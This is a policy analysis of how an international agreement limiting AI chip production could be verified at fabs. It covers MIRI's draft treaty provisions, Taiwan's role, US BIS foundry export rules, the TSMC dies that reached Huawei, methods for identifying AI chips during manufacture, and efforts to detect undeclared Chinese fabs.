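A member state with credible information about a violation could ask for a challenge inspection at any suspected site. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. During that time, other states could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspection team's members. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors to prevent long arguments about names. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

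With twenty-four hours' warning, an operator could not dismantle an undeclared production line, but it could destroy a few containers of mislabelled wafers on site without taking anything through the gate. The warning could also be longer, because the accused has five days to reply if the accuser first raises its concern through the draft's dispute procedure. The search at the gate would begin only after the Council had called the inspection.

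The draft's main weakness is that inspections require consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries it mainly concerns, could each block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the accuser would have to rely on its own intelligence to learn more. The limit of 20 visits a year also covers data centres and research sites, not only fabs.

Article X would try to make up for this with better protection for informants. It would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An employer could then not sue an engineer for reporting AI wafers on a production line meant for phone chips. The engineer would still have to leave the country, and the draft promises travel documents and secure transit to help with that.

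If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII goes further than most arms control treaties by authorising sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. Diverting chips from a fab could be part of the evidence for such a strike.

### How Taiwan could take part

Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare that it follows the chip agreement and open its fabs to routine and challenge inspections. They cite Taiwan's nuclear safeguards as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States.

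The precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without anyone settling its legal status. But a chip agreement would raise harder problems, because this draft ties trade to membership. By default, non-members would not get chipmaking equipment, so without a special exception TSMC could lose its supply of lithography machines from ASML. If Taiwan were treated as a member instead, each purchase for an AI chip line would need the Executive Council's consent. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would then have a veto over the expansion of the island's most important industry.

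Taiwan would have no vote on any of this. But the draft leaves the Council's membership open to negotiation, and Taiwan's control of leading-edge production should give it a lot of leverage. A three-way agreement like the nuclear one might limit who can enter Taiwan's fabs and what they can take away, but the draft does not work out these terms.

### What the annexes would have to settle

Article VI leaves its most technical questions to annexes that nobody has written: what counts as an AI chip, which plants count as AI chip plants, and which monitoring methods to use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA. But for a fab, much of the difficulty is in these details.

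The draft provisionally defines an AI chip as one designed primarily for AI computations, including GPUs, TPUs and neural processing units, plus other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Phone processors contain small neural processing units, and gamers buy GPUs, so a strict reading could cover a large share of a leading fab's output. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips. They would measure a cluster's total computing power and require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. That works in a data centre, but a wafer in a fab doesn't belong to a cluster yet, so inspectors there would need a test for individual chips. Existing export rules are the obvious place to look for one.

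Their commentary is also inconsistent about how hard it is to monitor chip production. In one passage they say it is more complicated than monitoring missile production, because it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does. In another they repeat the website's claim that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, which is true of finished chips but of little help at the fab.

The list of plants could include only a few or run to dozens. The commentary suggests that only two or three plants support the 5-nanometre process on which TSMC made most AI chips in 2025. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants for cutting-edge AI chips in 2024, while *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* refers to dozens of highly advanced fabs. HBM and packaging plants would add to these counts. Each extra plant adds another set of trade secrets and another place where a government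 might refuse access.

The technical body could update the annexes as chips change, but either the United States or China could veto an update. Either country would have a reason to veto one if its companies had found a profitable design just outside the definition.

### How feasible is fab inspection?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as highly feasible and estimates that this would take less than a year to design and set up. Inspectors would check that a fab's capacity matches what was declared, that it makes and ships nothing unauthorised, and that it builds any agreed security features into its chips. The paper rates the feasibility of tracking machines and raw materials as "medium" and estimates one to three years for setting it up, partly because it isn't clear that the materials are specific enough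 to AI to be worth tracking.

A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. They assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and that governments could find the thousands of people needed. They call their assumptions "very optimistic", and say that they made the estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them. A high rating therefore means that determined governments could probably do the monitoring with existing technology. It is not evidence that a fab owner would agree to it or that inspectors would catch a clever cheater.

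*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* came out in July 2025 and rates fab inspection only "medium". This is compatible with the earlier paper's higher rating because the scales differ. In the later paper, "medium" means that putting a measure into practice would take significant effort, and the earlier paper mostly set that effort aside. Neither rating is independent of the draft agreement, because Scher helped to write both papers and the agreement.

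Even a setup time of less than a year could be expensive. Read literally, Article VI would stop AI chip production at every plant that had no monitoring when the agreement took effect. Unless governments installed it beforehand, the world's AI chip lines could stand idle for months. New fabs could be easier to monitor. The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are simple to inspect, and chipmakers could do something similar for future plants.

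### Banning new AI chips instead

The draft keeps the website's fallback, a ban on all new AI chips. Under that ban, inspectors would have to confirm that each fab was making only other kinds of chips or had shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* develops a similar idea, which it calls a "chip production moratorium".

A ban would give up more of AI's benefits than monitored production would, though gradually. Data centres could keep running the chips they had, but those chips would wear out or become obsolete over several years and could not be replaced. Monitored production would let hospitals, companies and ordinary users keep their AI services for as long as the agreement lasted.

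The ban would be simpler to check in some ways, because inspectors would have no new serial numbers to record and no shipments to follow. The moratorium proposal argues that rival states could easily verify it, since they would only need to know that nobody was making cutting-edge chips. This is convincing for closed plants, and the paper gives verified fab shutdown its highest readiness rating, since outsiders could check it with satellite images and electricity readings. But if fabs went on making phone chips, the ban would need inspectors inside them, just as monitored production would.

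Breakout time depends on what happens to existing chips and machines as well as on new production:

| Arrangement | Benefits lost | What inspectors must check | Time to break out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored production | Fewest | Every AI chip, from fab to data centre | Shortest, since the state already has working chips |
| Ban, with fabs making phone chips | AI services shrink as chips age | That no AI wafers are among the phone wafers | Short at first; later about four months for the first new chips |
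| Ban, with fabs and existing chips destroyed | AI services and advanced phone chips | That the plants stay shut and nobody builds new ones | Perhaps a decade or more |

The four months in the second row are the earlier estimate based on Epoch AI's lead times. Making enough chips for a large data centre would take longer. The decade in the last row is a rough estimate by Scher and colleagues. They decided against this option because they believe states can monitor chips well enough and that the extra time isn't clearly worth losing every AI chip.

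The draft's withdrawal rules are also meant to lengthen breakout time. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to leave to build AI would be unlikely to cooperate. The paper cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It suggests stronger measures that states could add, such as chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

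A late ban could still stop further growth in AI computing power, but it would leave a large stock for inspectors to watch. The 2025 moratorium proposal projected that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, each year of delay would multiply the computing power in existence when the ban began by about 3.2 (the square root of ten).

### Two earlier proposals

Andrea Miotti drafted a treaty in 2023 that covered large stocks of AI hardware but not the fabs that make it. Under that draft, a state's declarations could have seemed complete while a fab supplied chips to an undeclared site, unless someone found the site.

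Belfield's 2024 proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement relies more on trade. States that comply with its rules would get access to AI chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear energy to states that give up nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft contains the same bargain, since it largely reserves AI chips and the machines to make them for members, but it adds inspections of fabs. Belfield's approach would probably intrude less on fabs. It would also have less influence over a country that can make its own chips, because that country would have little to fear from losing foreign supplies. China is moving toward making its own, so an agreement with China would need something like Article VI of MIRI's draft.

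### Objections and replies

Some states would object that the draft treats them unequally. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are essential to the supply chain but would have no vote on the initial Council, and ASML would need American and Chinese consent to sell its machines to AI chip plants. The draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would accept the same limits as everyone else. But only those two would have a veto to protect them from unwelcome inspections. Adding the main chipmaking countries to the Council would partly address the objection, but every new member with a veto would make decisions harder.

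Chipmakers would lose revenue even if their AI lines kept running. An output cap would end the rapid growth they are now building for, and a ban on large training runs would reduce demand. Article VIII would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, which could slow progress in phone chips because they use the same production processes. *If Anyone Builds It* expects fairly small effects on other products, which is reasonable for existing phone chips but less so for future ones. The draft discusses paying the owners of AI chips for moving them into monitored data centres, but Article VI offers no such payment to fab owners, who would bear much of the cost.

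Another objection is that countries outside the agreement would race ahead. MIRI concedes that such countries would be costly to monitor and could attract researchers. Their companies could also undercut firms that have to follow the rules, and those firms might then lobby their own governments not to join. But MIRI argues that outsiders would lack chips, because if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, nobody else could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that cheaper rivals would lose their best markets.

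This answer is good only if the coalition includes both China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement would be hardest to get. Without China, the largest non-member would have its own 7-nanometre-class fabs, its own lithography programme and a strong reason to expand both. The same applies to a coalition without the United States.

The remaining obstacle is a lack of political will, which MIRI admits. Its *Summary* (2026) argues that many policies seemed politically impossible until a crisis, public pressure or a change of mind among leaders. This is true, but it doesn't make any particular policy likely. President Trump's remark in September about not "putting on brakes" suggests that the American government is still far from accepting limits on its chip industry.

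Slowing down has some support within AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People could agree with that and still oppose foreign inspectors in fabs, and the companies that would have to admit the inspectors are mostly chipmakers.

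MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China would begin by tracking AI hardware within their own borders, sharing limited information and starting research on verification. They would then set up secure channels and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate binding limits and test verification methods together only after that. Monitoring of chip production would start at this later stage, but a government could let researchers test the methods in a willing fab well before a treaty.

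## Export rules that already ask foundries whether a chip is an AI chip

MIRI's draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. The United States already has a definition and expects foundries to apply it to their customers' orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wrote it mainly to keep AI chips from China. The rules also apply to foreign foundries such as TSMC, because they use American tools and software to make chips.

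These export rules are the closest existing thing to a test at the fab, and foundries have worked with them for almost two years. They are still far from an inspection regime. BIS relies mostly on companies to check each other, and it wants to control who gets AI chips, whereas a safeguards agreement would control how many a fab makes.

### A definition that a foundry cannot easily check

BIS scores chips by their "total processing performance". This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS restricts data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The H100 scores about 15,800.

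BIS also has a lower limit, which restricts a data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 if its score divided by its die area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. A chip that scored 4,800, the main limit, would have that density if it measured 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The lower limit therefore covers smaller chips with at least as much performance per square millimetre as a full-size chip at the main limit. Neither limit covers a chip that scores below 1,600, so a designer could in theory replace one H100 with ten chips just under that score, although the chips would lose a lot of speed passing data to each other.

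A foundry can't determine this score by inspecting a wafer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, explains that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. Foundries had mostly relied on what the customer told them.

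BIS had already tried a physical test in October 2023, when it told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to package it into a more powerful product. For the 2025 rule, BIS chose two properties that companies can establish for themselves: the process generation, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package.

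### The presumption and how to rebut it

The rule covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or better, which includes nearly all modern phone processors. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume the chip is a restricted data-centre chip and follow the licensing rules for those chips, unless the company can rebut the presumption.

A foundry can show that a chip is not an AI chip with a datasheet from a designer that BIS trusts. The 2025 rule named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, after officials reviewed their ownership, record of following export rules and history of buying advanced chips. The rule also lets foundries use datasheets from "authorised" designers, which BIS has not vetted in this way. These designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers low-risk,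 and no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A foundry that relies on an authorised designer must report to BIS every quarter which chips it sold for that designer and how many. It must also fill in a form that lists warning signs, such as a customer who pays too much or a shipment whose final destination is a freight company.

If the designer has neither status, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Any of 24 approved packaging companies can also attest to this. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. As published, the rule gave no higher figure for 2028.

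Companies can estimate a product's transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a product reaches the 30-billion limit with 300 square millimetres of silicon; at 200 million, it takes 150. This estimate is usually too high because no real design fills every space, so in borderline cases the company can run standard software on the design file to get a better one. The rough method would suit inspectors because it requires only a die's dimensions and the process's transistor density.

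The 30-billion line sorts products less well than one might hope. The transistor counts below are the makers' own:

| Chip | Main use | Transistors | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phones | 19 billion | Yes |
| Apple M3 Max | Laptops | 92 billion | No |
| Nvidia H100 | Training and running AI models | 80 billion | No |
| Groq's first AI processor | Running AI models | 26.8 billion | Yes |

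Apple's laptop chip has more transistors than Nvidia's AI chip, but it causes no trouble under the export rules because Apple is an approved designer and can state the chip's performance. Groq's processor is more worrying because it is below the transistor line but does up to 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a score of 6,000, well above the limit of 4,800. It was on the market years before the rule, yet BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a product below the line would be an advanced AI chip. Inspectors could use the line to decide which products to look at first, but they would also have to check some products below it.

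A treaty could borrow the export rules' presumption and count every advanced wafer as an AI wafer until the operator showed otherwise. A fab would then gain nothing by keeping poor records. The list of trusted designers would work less well in a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat could get a false datasheet from a designer it controlled.

The quarterly reports would also be too slow. A foundry could wait until 31 May to report a sale made on 1 February, and the dies could be made into finished AI chips in those four months.

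Approved designers and packaging companies must keep records and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. These reviews are the closest the rule comes to inspection, but it does not specify what the officials would examine or how often they would come.

### What is in force in December 2026

BIS tightened the rule last month with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals mostly with data centres but also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut the presumption. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

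The presumption remains, but a transistor count no longer helps if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of a list of countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the list consists of three existing groups of countries of concern, which include China and Russia, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Designers there generally need to be approved or authorised. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the purpose as stopping Chinese companies from setting up fronts in South-East Asia, splitting a design so that each part stays under the transistor limit, and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make the parts.

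Under the November rule, a foundry or packaging company also needs a licence to export a restricted chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. This affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli companies cannot become authorised designers, so those without full approval face immediate disruption.

Authorised status is temporary. Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer that has applied can count as authorised for 180 days. BIS expected the extra time to produce about 20 more approved designers.

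In less than two years, BIS has come to rely less on a chip's physical properties and more on who ordered it. This is reasonable for export controls, where the foundry is usually honest and the customer may not be. Relying on the customer's identity would help much less under a treaty that applied to every customer, including reputable ones.

### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

The 2025 rule followed a serious failure of the older system. American rules forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, later ordered 7-nanometre chips from TSMC.

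In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the Commerce Department. Reuters reported that the die matched one that Sophgo had ordered, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that more than 2 million dies were involved. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so even the lower estimate is enough for about a million chips, before losses in packaging. That is ten times the upper end of the range Baker considered a serious violation.

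In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with its more advanced AI chips. In January 2025 BIS issued the foundry rule and put 16 companies, including Sophgo, on its Entity List, so exports to them require a licence. One reason it gave for the listings was the "risk of diversion to Huawei", as quoted in JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC said it was cooperating with the department and had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

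If the 2025 rule had been in force, TSMC would have had more reason to stop the order. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC could not have relied on its datasheet. To release the dies as unrestricted, TSMC or an approved packaging company would have had to attest to the transistor count of the final product.

### Which safeguard would have caught it earlier?

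Under a ban on AI chips, random sampling would probably have exposed the scheme quickly. Suppose TSMC made 3 million dies over two years, at 60 to a wafer, in a fab like the earlier illustrative one, which processes 50,000 wafers a month. Those dies would take up 50,000 of the fab's 1.2 million wafers, or about 4%. Inspectors who could recognize an AI die would have a 90% chance of finding one after examining only 55 random wafers, which would take about a week at 230 samples a month.

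Sampling in the fab would have achieved little under a counting agreement, because Sophgo's wafers would have been legal and TSMC would have recorded them correctly under the customer's name. The false information was about where the chips were going. To learn their real destination, inspectors would have had to follow the dies beyond the fab or run Baker's random serial-number checks on Sophgo. If nearly all the dies had gone to Huawei, the first few checks would have revealed a problem.

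Inspectors might also have compared the order with earlier ones. TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the cut-off, and software could have flagged the resemblance if the new die shared parts of its layout. To run the comparison, TSMC would have needed either Sophgo's permission or a treaty that overrode the contract.

A private company exposed the scheme by examining a finished chip in a laboratory. A treaty organisation could do the same cheaply by buying AI chips wherever they are on sale and tracing the dies back to a fab. But it would learn of a violation only after the chips had left the factory, in this case perhaps millions of them, and it could not buy chips that a government kept for its own use.

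Treaty inspectors would also have to prepare for a harder case, in which the fab takes part in the deception and could keep the wafers out of the inspectors' sample. Nothing made public suggests that TSMC knew where the dies were going, and it reported the problem to the authorities.

### American permissions for Korean fabs in China

The United States has also set terms for fabs inside China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes ordinary working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. All three sites depend on American equipment. When BIS restricted exports of that equipment in October 2022, it gave the two companies a one-year exemption, which it replaced a year later with a standing permission.

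It did so through its "validated end-user" programme, which lets an approved site receive listed American items without a separate licence for each. The site's owner must report to BIS every year on what it has received, keep records and accept on-site reviews. In China, American officials arrange these visits with the Chinese commerce ministry. BIS later asked designers and packaging companies seeking approval for much the same information and commitments.

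These terms show that a fab in China can operate while a foreign government checks on it. But the reports cover only equipment, so they would help detect undeclared machines at a declared site and would not show whether a DRAM line had begun to make dies for HBM.

In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the standing permissions at the end of the year. It planned to license what the companies needed to keep their existing fabs running, but not what they needed to expand or modernise them, and it expected about 1,000 additional licence applications a year. In December, according to Reuters, BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual approvals for 2026. According to National Law Review, the validated end-user programme remains in place under the November 2026 rule.

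Annual approval gives the United States a regular chance to respond to anything suspicious. It also leaves owners of multibillion-dollar fabs unsure whether they can maintain them the following year, even if they have followed every rule. A treaty that worked this way would let a government shut down a compliant fab for unrelated political reasons. The treaty could instead renew permissions automatically unless inspectors reported a specific problem.

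As with Belfield's proposal, such terms would have less hold over a Chinese fab that could buy Chinese machines.

### How to recognise an AI chip during production

The export rules rely on the finished package, which does not exist until weeks after the wafers leave the fab. Inspectors who want to know sooner whether a chip is an AI chip would have to combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

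The simplest is **die size**. By the earlier approximation, a wafer holds about 63 whole dies the size of the H100's but about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres. A person can see the difference without a microscope once a few layers are in place, and a camera could record the grid without resolving any circuits. This exposes few secrets, because rivals can measure a die once the product is on sale, though it might reveal the size of an unreleased one.

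But AI chips don't have to use large dies. AMD's MI300X, a data-centre AI chip from 2023, has eight computing dies of only about 115 square millimetres each. On the wafer they would look roughly like phone processors. Designers have good commercial reasons to split chips this way, since a defect then ruins only a small die. A cheater could give the same explanation.

The **transistor count** is a better measure than die size because it accounts for how dense the process is. A rough count reveals almost no new information, but a more exact one requires the customer's design file. A designer can stay under the limit by using an older, less dense process, as with Groq's 14-nanometre processor, or by splitting the design across several dies. Each MI300X computing die would fall well under a 30-billion limit. The whole product, with 153 billion transistors, exceeds that limit under the BIS method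 only because BIS adds up all the advanced logic dies in a package.

**Photomasks** reveal far more, because they carry the entire circuit. An expert could find the large repeated blocks that multiply matrices, even in a split design, and estimate how much of the die they fill. Phone processors contain such blocks too, so the treaty would have to set a maximum share, and a designer could stay just below it. A company like Apple or Nvidia would also object most to a foreign inspector seeing its masks. A computer inside the fab could analyse the mask files and give inspectors only the result, if both sides trusted the computer.

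Inspectors would also need to check that the fab was using the masks they had approved, since it could show them one set and run another at night. They could register each set and have sensors on the lithography machines record which mask was loaded for each wafer. They would then need to examine each design only once, which would also reduce the exposure of trade secrets.

**Memory interfaces** help inspectors identify AI chips near the end of production, when the fab adds the die's outer contacts. One stack of HBM3-generation memory needs 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 on a typical phone processor, and these take up long strips of the die. Inspectors could look for the strips without learning much else about the design. But a designer can use phone-type memory instead, or put the interface on another die, as AMD did in the MI300X, where the HBM connects to base dies beneath the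 computing dies. The computing dies still need thousands of fine connections to the base dies, so inspectors should look for any unusually dense set of contacts, whatever it connects to.

Fabs and their contractors also run **electrical tests** on finished wafers. They press a probe card, a plate of tiny needles, against the contacts of each die. Each design normally needs its own card, so the card shows the layout of the contacts but not the circuits underneath. The test results could show how many computing units a die has and how fast they run, which is close to what BIS's score measures. The results would also show the fab's yield. A designer could cheat by writing a test that switches on only part of the chip, or by disabling some units and restoring them after the inspection.

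Independent tests of finished chips would be harder to manipulate. In January 2026, the United States set conditions for licensing certain AI chips to China, including a requirement that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before export. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, also cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, and forbid diverting foundry capacity from those customers. To check that last condition, an official would need to know how a foundry divides its wafers between customers, which is the kind of information a safeguards agreement would require.

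Inspecting packaging gives the clearest evidence, because inspectors can see the logic dies and the HBM side by side. It exposes the packaging company's methods and its customers' upcoming products, but inspectors would not need to see the circuits. Splitting a chip into small dies doesn't help a cheater if all the dies end up in one package. The cheater would have to spread the dies over several packages, which makes them work together more slowly, or send them to a secret packaging plant.

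Inspectors could guard against a secret plant by requiring the fab to account for every advanced die that leaves it, including those for phones. This would add a lot of record-keeping, because phone dies far outnumber AI dies. Inspectors could limit the work by recording die sizes and contacts on every product line and following only the unclear cases to the packaging plant. A laptop processor like the M3 Max would often be unclear. Inspectors could mark a few dozen of its dies at the fab and check about two months later whether they had become laptop chips. If the treaty copied the American presumption, the whole batch would count as AI chips until the operator could show inspectors the marked dies in laptop chips.

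## China's chip industry and the search for undeclared fabs

Sampling wafers and checking customers' orders depend on knowing where the fabs are. China is the best available test of whether outsiders could find a secret plant. The United States has tried to hold back advanced chipmaking there since 2019, so its government, research firms and newspapers have looked hard for new production, and Chinese companies have had good reasons to hide it.

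The test is imperfect because no agreement required China to declare anything and most of the companies were already well known. A government breaking a treaty would probably hide more, but inspectors under a treaty would have rights that analysts now lack.

### What outsiders found, and when

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. The phone caused alarm in Washington because American rules had aimed to keep SMIC from making anything better than 10 nanometres. But SMIC had sold simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and perhaps by July 2021, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

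SMIC's fabs were publicly known, and American officials had approved many of the sales that equipped them. CSIS cites a count of 188 export licences, worth nearly $42 billion, granted to SMIC's suppliers in the six months to April 2021. Outsiders knew much less about how well SMIC's engineers could use the machines, which a complete list of the equipment would not have shown. CSIS concludes that SMIC needed skill and experience, but not necessarily more equipment, to move from cryptocurrency-mining chips to more complex ones.

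Huawei's own fabs were harder to trace because they operate under other names. In 2023 the American chip industry's trade association warned that Huawei had a hidden network of five fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. In 2025 the Financial Times linked Huawei to three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*. The newspaper relied on satellite images, visits and people familiar with the matter.

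China kept its work on EUV lithography much quieter. In December 2025, Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) revealed that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype machine early that year, which filled nearly a whole factory floor. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the prototype had not yet made working chips, and the target for doing so was 2028, or more likely 2030. ASML's chief executive had earlier said that China would need "many, many years" to build such machines. The prototype shows that the work was further along than most outsiders thought, though it doesn't prove him wrong. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

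| What outsiders missed at first | When it began or existed | When it became public | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 7-nanometre production | July 2022 at the latest, perhaps July 2021 | July 2022; widely noticed in August 2023 | Chips on sale |
| Huawei's links to other companies' fabs | About 2022 | 2023 to 2025 | Industry sources, machine purchases, satellite images |
| The EUV prototype | Early 2025 | December 2025 | People who knew the project |

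Intelligence agencies may have known all of this earlier. But if they took as long as the public did, a cheater could have produced finished chips before anyone noticed the fab. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, as reported by Tom's Hardware. That is about twice the four months implied by Epoch AI's lead times, but still shorter than some of these delays.

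### How many AI chips does China make?

Outsiders also disagree about how much known fabs produce. In SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, and said a reported figure of 200,000 was significantly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. The two estimates may not be independent, since Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis data elsewhere in its model.

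The estimates for 2026 differ even more. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats one that Bloomberg got from sources inside or close to Huawei.

| Source | Estimate or plan for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 chips | Ascend 910C chips, using only Chinese HBM |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | About 600,000 chips | Ascend 910C only |
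| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | Up to 1.6 million dies | All Ascend models |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | All Ascend models, median estimate |

The estimates differ partly because some count dies and others count chips. Huawei's newest models use two logic dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's figure. The lowest estimate was based on the assumption that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and have to rely on Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 chips in 2026, so that part of the forecast has held up well. But Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will make another 750,000 chips with slower memory, probably the kind used in phones, and about 510,000 with stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

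Patel and colleagues considered slower memory and thought it unsuitable for leading language models. They didn't foresee that Huawei would get around the memory bottleneck by designing a chip for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. An inspection system that relied on HBM to count AI chips would also have missed this chip, and with it about half of Huawei's output.

Estimates of wafer production differ at least as much. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called this estimate conservative. Two months later, Nikkei's sources put the whole country's advanced output at less than 20,000 wafers. The difference between capacity and output probably doesn't explain the gap, because SMIC was running its fabs nearly full. According to Reuters, Nikkei also reported a target of another 500,000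 wafers of capacity by 2030.

Company accounts are inconclusive evidence of AI chip production. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and credited AI-related demand. But the products SMIC named were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, not the processors that train models. Those processors also have customers besides Huawei. Its rival Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

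These disagreements hardly matter for judging whether China is close to matching American output, which it clearly is not. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, the share is only 6%.

Verifying a treaty cap requires far more precision. If Nvidia's output is 23 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI estimates, the difference between 4% and 6% of that is about 460,000. Baker's threshold for a serious violation was 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A cheater could hide several serious violations within the margin of error of a careful outside estimate, so such estimates can't replace counting inside the fabs.

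### How small could a secret fab be?

Most signs of a fab get weaker as the fab gets smaller, and a secret fab would not have to be large. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. By the earlier approximation, a wafer holds about 143 whole dies of that size. If half of them work, making 100,000 chips a year would take about 2,800 wafers, or 230 a month. A large commercial fab can process 50,000 wafers a month.

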